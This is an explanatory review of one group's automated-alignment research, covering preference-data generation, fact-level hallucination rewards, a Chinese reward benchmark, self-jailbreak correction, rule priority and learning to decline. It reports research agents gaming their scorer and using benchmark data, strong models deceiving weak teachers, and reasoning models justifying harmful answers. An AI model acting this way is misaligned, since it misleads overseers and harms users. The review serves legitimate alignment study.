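Because the paper surveys post-training, it has no category of methods for containing a system that resists correction. Cao and colleagues do, however, call human oversight "crucial" even as systems gain autonomy, and warn that training models against each other could produce more deceptive and persuasive agents. They also cite a study in which strong models deceived their weak teachers to gain reward. Their discussion of safeguards is brief and relies on outside efforts such as OpenAI's risk thresholds and the safety frameworks of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The group's own methods, including AutoAlign and Self-Steering Optimization, also concern post-training.

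In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes direct work, which makes a particular system better aligned, from empirical research, which involves running experiments, and conceptual research, which involves working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Nearly all of the survey is about automating direct work. Cao and colleagues discuss research only in the last paragraph, where they hope that models might one day study alignment themselves and so improve their own safety.

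They presented this as the most optimistic projection, and elsewhere remarked that agents still struggled with tasks that take people several hours. That remark is out of date. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the weak-to-strong problem. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results for five days, or 800 hours of combined work. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the correctly trained model 80%, a method that scored 65% would close a quarter of the gap. The agents closed 97% of the gap, while two of the researchers had closed 23% after seven days of tuning earlier methods.

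The achievement was narrower than that number suggests. The agents could submit unlimited solutions for scoring, and some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Their best method carried over to mathematics and coding problems. But when Wen and colleagues tried another leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. This fits the survey's closing vision, in which models would produce alignment research and people would assess it.

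Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten faults, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Agents spent up to 48 hours on each fault, devising ways to retrain small models. Their leading methods improved on the original model for all ten faults, on a test the agents had never seen. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had offered any. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also caught and excluded cheating, such as secretly using benchmark data, in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.

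They chose these faults because public benchmarks can already measure them. They contrast these faults with harder problems such as scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't reliably judge), where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. Cao and colleagues began their case for automation with the problem of scalable oversight.

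## Which alignment methods has the group tested, and how well do they work?

The group has tried to generate training judgements automatically, to get more use from a small number of human judgements, and to correct faults in how models reason. The scores below come from the teams that devised the methods, not from independent tests. Lin was a corresponding author of Self-Steering Optimization, one of the four main studies, and a middle author of the other three.

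### Generating preference data without annotators

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same query, making the chosen one more likely and the rejected one less likely. In *Self-Steering Optimization*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2024) aimed to have a model produce such pairs itself. Lin was the third of ten authors and a corresponding author, along with Bowen Yu.

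A simple way to pair a better answer with a worse one is to have the model answer the same query under two opposite principles. In one example, a user wants three similes arranged in order. The good principle is to work out what the similes have in common and explain the order, while the bad one is to ignore the request and be vague. The first answer will nearly always be better, so the pair is accurate. But the model would hardly ever give the second answer without the bad principle, so training it to avoid that answer teaches it little. Researchers call a response "on-policy" if the model is likely to produce it anyway.

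Self-Steering Optimization (SSO) aims for pairs that are both accurate and close to on-policy:

1. A language model writes a good and a bad principle for each query.
2. The model to be aligned answers the query three times: under the good principle, under the bad one and with no principle.
3. The researchers use these answers to train a data generator, which starts as a copy of the model.
4. The generator writes new pairs, and the researchers train the original model on them with DPO.

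The third step is the new part. Its objective is the sum of two losses, which training makes as small as possible:

L⁺ = DPO(good principle: good answer over bad answer) + 0.1 × imitation(good answer)

L⁻ = DPO(bad principle: ordinary answer over good answer) + 0.1 × imitation(ordinary answer)

L⁺ keeps the chosen responses good. L⁻ trains the generator to respond to a bad principle with something like the ordinary answer, which the model gave with no principle, and to avoid the good answer. The rejected responses then resemble what the model normally writes but are still worse than the chosen ones. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the ordinary answer in L⁻ with the deliberately bad one, one model's main test score fell from 35.0 to 31.8. They also had GPT-4 judge pairs for 200 queries, and SSO's pairs were at least as accurate as those from the simple method.

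The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for answer length. UltraFeedback is an existing set of about 60,000 preference examples.

| Starting model | Before | UltraFeedback | Opposite principles | SSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 20.6 | 22.0 | 29.5 | 35.0 |
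| Qwen2 7B, instruction-tuned | 20.1 | 20.2 | 37.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, official chat version | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, official chat version | 19.5 | 20.4 | 34.7 | 36.5 |

SSO also raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 44.6 to 52.3. It helped the official chat versions less, which their developers had already aligned. On school mathematics, the official Qwen2's score fell from 81.0 to 78.5 with SSO but rose to 82.3 with UltraFeedback.

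SSO's large lead over UltraFeedback depends on the training algorithm. When Xiang and colleagues replaced DPO with a related algorithm, IPO, SSO's lead on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 shrank from 13 points to about three (51.4 against 48.1). On the official Qwen2, UltraFeedback scored higher than SSO, 30.9 against 28.4.

Xiang and colleagues also say that SSO works without external models, but in their main runs a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the principles. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote them instead, Llama 3 lost only one point, while Qwen2 dropped from 43.0 to 38.6. SSO therefore removes the need for annotators but still benefits from a stronger model.

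### Rewarding an answer fact by fact

Preference pairs rank whole answers, but a single answer often mixes true and false statements. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) reward each fact separately. Their method, RLFH, uses reinforcement learning to reduce hallucination, the tendency of models to make up facts. Lin was seventh of eleven authors, and Yaojie Lu and Ben He were the corresponding authors.

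One of their examples asks whether Arthur's Magazine or First for Women started first. The model answers that Arthur's Magazine probably did, adding that Arthur K. Watson possibly founded it in 1923 and that First for Women began in 1989. The same model then splits its answer into single facts and compares each with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. According to these passages, Arthur's Magazine ran from 1844 to 1846, and First for Women did begin in 1989.

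The model gives each fact a verdict and rates its usefulness from 1 to 5. The truth reward is the verdict's value multiplied by a weight for usefulness. For Qwen2.5-7B, a correct fact is worth 0.45, an unverifiable one −1.0 and a wrong one −1.7, with intermediate values for hedged statements.

| Fact | Verdict | Usefulness | Truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur's Magazine started first | Correct | 5 | 0.45 × 1.25 = 0.56 |
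| It was founded in 1923 | Wrong | 4 | −1.7 × 1.0 = −1.70 |
| Arthur K. Watson founded it | Unverifiable | 2 | −1.0 × 0.1 = −0.10 |
| First for Women began in 1989 | Correct | 4 | 0.45 × 1.0 = 0.45 |

The first verdict is Wen and colleagues' own. The other verdicts are plausible readings of the passages, and the usefulness ratings are illustrative.

Wrong facts cost nearly four times as much as correct ones earn, so a model could do well by saying almost nothing. To prevent this, each sentence also earns an information reward:

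information reward = 1.2 × ln(1 + sum of the usefulness weights)

The sentence about 1923 and Watson receives a reward of 1.2 × ln(1 + 1.0 + 0.1), or 0.89. Its truth reward is −1.80, so its total is about −0.9, compared with about 1.5 for the opening sentence. The program attaches each truth reward to the last token of the relevant fact, so training can discourage the invented date without discouraging the correct statement before it.

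Wen and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 questions and used the larger Qwen2.5-72B to judge what share of the facts in their answers were correct. Across three test sets, the average rose from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The best rival method, tested on Llama, reached 65.3%. Rewarding each fact separately helped, since a single reward for the whole answer raised Llama's average only to 64.7%.

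Some of the improvement came from caution. After training, Qwen answered 59% of requests for biographies, down from 73%. Its average answer had fewer wrong facts (15.5 instead of 23.1) but also fewer correct ones (17.5 instead of 20.9). Llama did better on the type of question used in training, where correct facts per answer rose from 4.6 to 6.2 and wrong ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1. Over 40% of the facts in both models' biographies were still wrong or unsupported.

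RLFH is safer than methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself, because Wikipedia provides information from outside the model. But the model still has to read that information correctly, and Wen and colleagues warn that a model could make errors and then approve them in a way that people would find hard to detect. Qwen scored the same with a fixed copy of the original model as judge, and Llama scored only about one point lower, so self-judging was not essential to the result. The practical advantage of self-judging is that developers don't need to run a second model.

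### Where human labels still mattered

Xueru Wen, the first author of the RLFH study, also led *Cheems* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), a project that relied on human judgement. It produced a Chinese benchmark for reward models and preference data for training them. Lin was eighth of twelve authors.

The benchmark has 1,146 prompts from public datasets and 1,346 instructions from real users, each with five responses from different models. Annotators compared the responses three at a time, in five overlapping groups per prompt. If they judged A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, a program treated the three as equal. Two people were supposed to judge each prompt independently. Each of the 29 annotators made about 40 comparisons a day, so one person would need more than 300 working days to make all of the roughly 12,500 comparisons once.

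The best existing reward model agreed with the annotators on about 75% of pairs, but scored 94% on RewardBench, the usual English test. Wen and colleagues then trained their own reward models on different kinds of data. The Chinese score below is the average of the share of pairs a model ordered correctly and the share of prompts it ranked without a mistake.

| Training data | Chinese benchmark | RewardBench |
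|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels | 0.549 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4o's labels, filtered | 0.634 | 0.917 |
| Human labels | 0.647 | 0.897 |
| Human and filtered GPT-4o labels | 0.657 | 0.919 |

The human labels covered only 3,260 prompts, compared with GPT-4o's 27,861, but gave a much better result in Chinese. GPT-4o contradicted itself more often than the annotators did and tended to favour whichever response came later. Wen and colleagues conclude that AI-generated data "struggles to fully capture human preferences", even in large quantities.

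This seems to conflict with the case for minimal labelling in the survey by Cao and colleagues, but the results in the second row of the table resolve much of the conflict. The researchers trained a reward model on the small human-labelled set and used it to remove inconsistent judgements from GPT-4o's labels. They also balanced the data so that longer responses did not win too often. These steps closed most of the gap with human labels, and in English the filtered labels did better than the human ones. A modest amount of careful human labelling can therefore improve a much larger automatic dataset, which fits "minimal" labelling but not SSO's aim of removing annotators completely.

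The gap may also be smaller than it appears in the table. The human training labels were made by the same procedure as the benchmark, so models trained on them may have learned these annotators' tastes. When Wen and colleagues tested existing datasets, UltraFeedback did slightly better than HH-RLHF, a well-known set of human judgements. Human labels are not automatically better, and it probably also matters how carefully they were made and how closely they match the intended use.

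Wen and colleagues list UltraFeedback among the datasets distilled from advanced language models, although Xiang and colleagues describe it as "annotated" data. SSO therefore beat another set of AI judgements, and a separate AI model decided the winner on AlpacaEval, so the results do not show that automatic data can match human preferences.

Human judgement also proved useful for evaluation. Wen and colleagues compared their human-labelled benchmark with a version labelled by GPT-4o, and the human version better predicted how well 26 reward models picked good responses. Developers who automate their training data may therefore still need people to check whether the automation worked. But Cheems covers ordinary requests that annotators with a bachelor's degree can judge, so it doesn't address Cao and colleagues' longer-term problem of supervising work that people can't evaluate.

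### When reasoning undoes a safety judgement

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that these models usually recognize when a request is harmful, but then justify helping anyway. The paper calls this self-jailbreak, after the "jailbreaks" that users write to get around a model's safeguards. Lin was seventh of nine authors, and Le Sun was the corresponding author.

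They gave models 2,000 harmful requests and divided the models' reasoning into three stages: identifying the risk, analysing it and choosing a response. The model had identified the risk at the first stage in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, and in 93.7% of those from DeepSeek-R1. In 57% to 59% of self-jailbreaks, the model treated a harmful answer as acceptable if it included a warning. In another 37% to 41%, it assumed that the user had an innocent purpose.

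Reasoning seems to contribute to the problem. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning switched on or off, and all three sizes gave harmful answers more often with it on. For the largest (32 billion parameters), the rate rose from 30.9% to 41.5%.

Earlier safety training often applied to the whole chain of thought and made models worse at other tasks. Mao and colleagues' remedy, Chain-of-Guardrail, changes only the steps that went wrong. The model first reasons about a harmful request as usual, and a classifier identifies the type of self-jailbreak. The researchers then correct the reasoning in one of two ways:

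- **Safety Recomposition** keeps the stage at which the model noticed the risk. The model rewrites the analysis and the decision, and the researchers train it on the corrected chain and a safe answer.
- **Safety Backtrack** keeps the whole original chain and adds a self-check that finds the mistake. Training covers only the self-check and the final answer, so the model sees the bad reasoning without learning to imitate it.

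That restriction matters for Safety Backtrack. When the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on the bad reasoning, the success rate of one type of jailbreak rose from 27% to 60%.

The next table gives average scores for Qwen3-32B. The safety column shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, so lower is better. The reasoning column shows accuracy in science, mathematics and coding. STAR-1 and SafeKey are earlier methods.

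| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 85.8 |
| STAR-1 | 14.9 | 77.0 |
| SafeKey | 9.6 | 75.0 |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9 | 83.6 |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1 | 84.9 |

Both versions made the model much safer with little loss of reasoning ability. Their safety advantage over SafeKey was less consistent. On Qwen3-8B, 9.4% of harmful requests got through with SafeKey and about 11.5% with the new methods, although SafeKey again reduced reasoning accuracy far more. On the 32-billion-parameter model with Safety Recomposition, jailbreaks still succeeded 17% of the time when another model had rewritten them to be more persuasive.

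None of the study's benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. This omission is important because all the training requests were harmful, and a model that had simply become quicker to refuse would do well on these safety tests. Mao and colleagues also did not test larger models, and they relied mostly on AI judges, though these agreed well with two human experts.

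Mao and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to identify self-jailbreak. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), published the same month as their study, describes the same failure under almost the same name, when the user makes no attempt to trick the model. Its examples also include models that assume a request has an innocent purpose. The paper provides independent evidence for the finding, but not for the remedy. *Self-ReSET* (2026), on training models to recover from unsafe reasoning, cites Mao and colleagues' study.

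### Rules, refusals and a toolkit

In *SoFA*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models to put an operator's rules above a user's instructions. Lin was fourth of eight authors. The team first tested existing models on 55 rules, such as one requiring dietary advice to end with a particular sentence. A model passed if it applied the rule to relevant questions, even when the user argued against it, and ignored the rule elsewhere. None passed more than 40% of the time. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 because it often applied rules to unrelated questions. The team then had GPT-3.5 generate about 20,000 rules and 42,000 instructions, some designed to break the rules, and reason about whether the rule or the instruction should take priority. They trained smaller models on the resulting answers and report less misaligned behaviour, including with rules that were not in the training data.

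In 2025, the group also released AutoAlign, a software toolkit for automated alignment.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to give up on problems they can't solve. Lin was fifth of eight authors. The main task was Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. Without special instructions, models almost never declined and often presented a wrong calculation as correct. The training gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The researchers also turned each failed attempt into an example of declining, because models so rarely declined on their own. On problems it failed to solve, Qwen3-14B gave a wrong answer instead of declining 78.6% of the time before the training and 1.0% after it. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 65.5% to 7.0%. The researchers report that the models kept their accuracy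 on Countdown and on Sudoku, which was not part of the training. With these rewards, an attempt scores better on average than declining only if its chance of success is above 50%. That threshold may suit puzzles, but developers would need a higher one where a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal.
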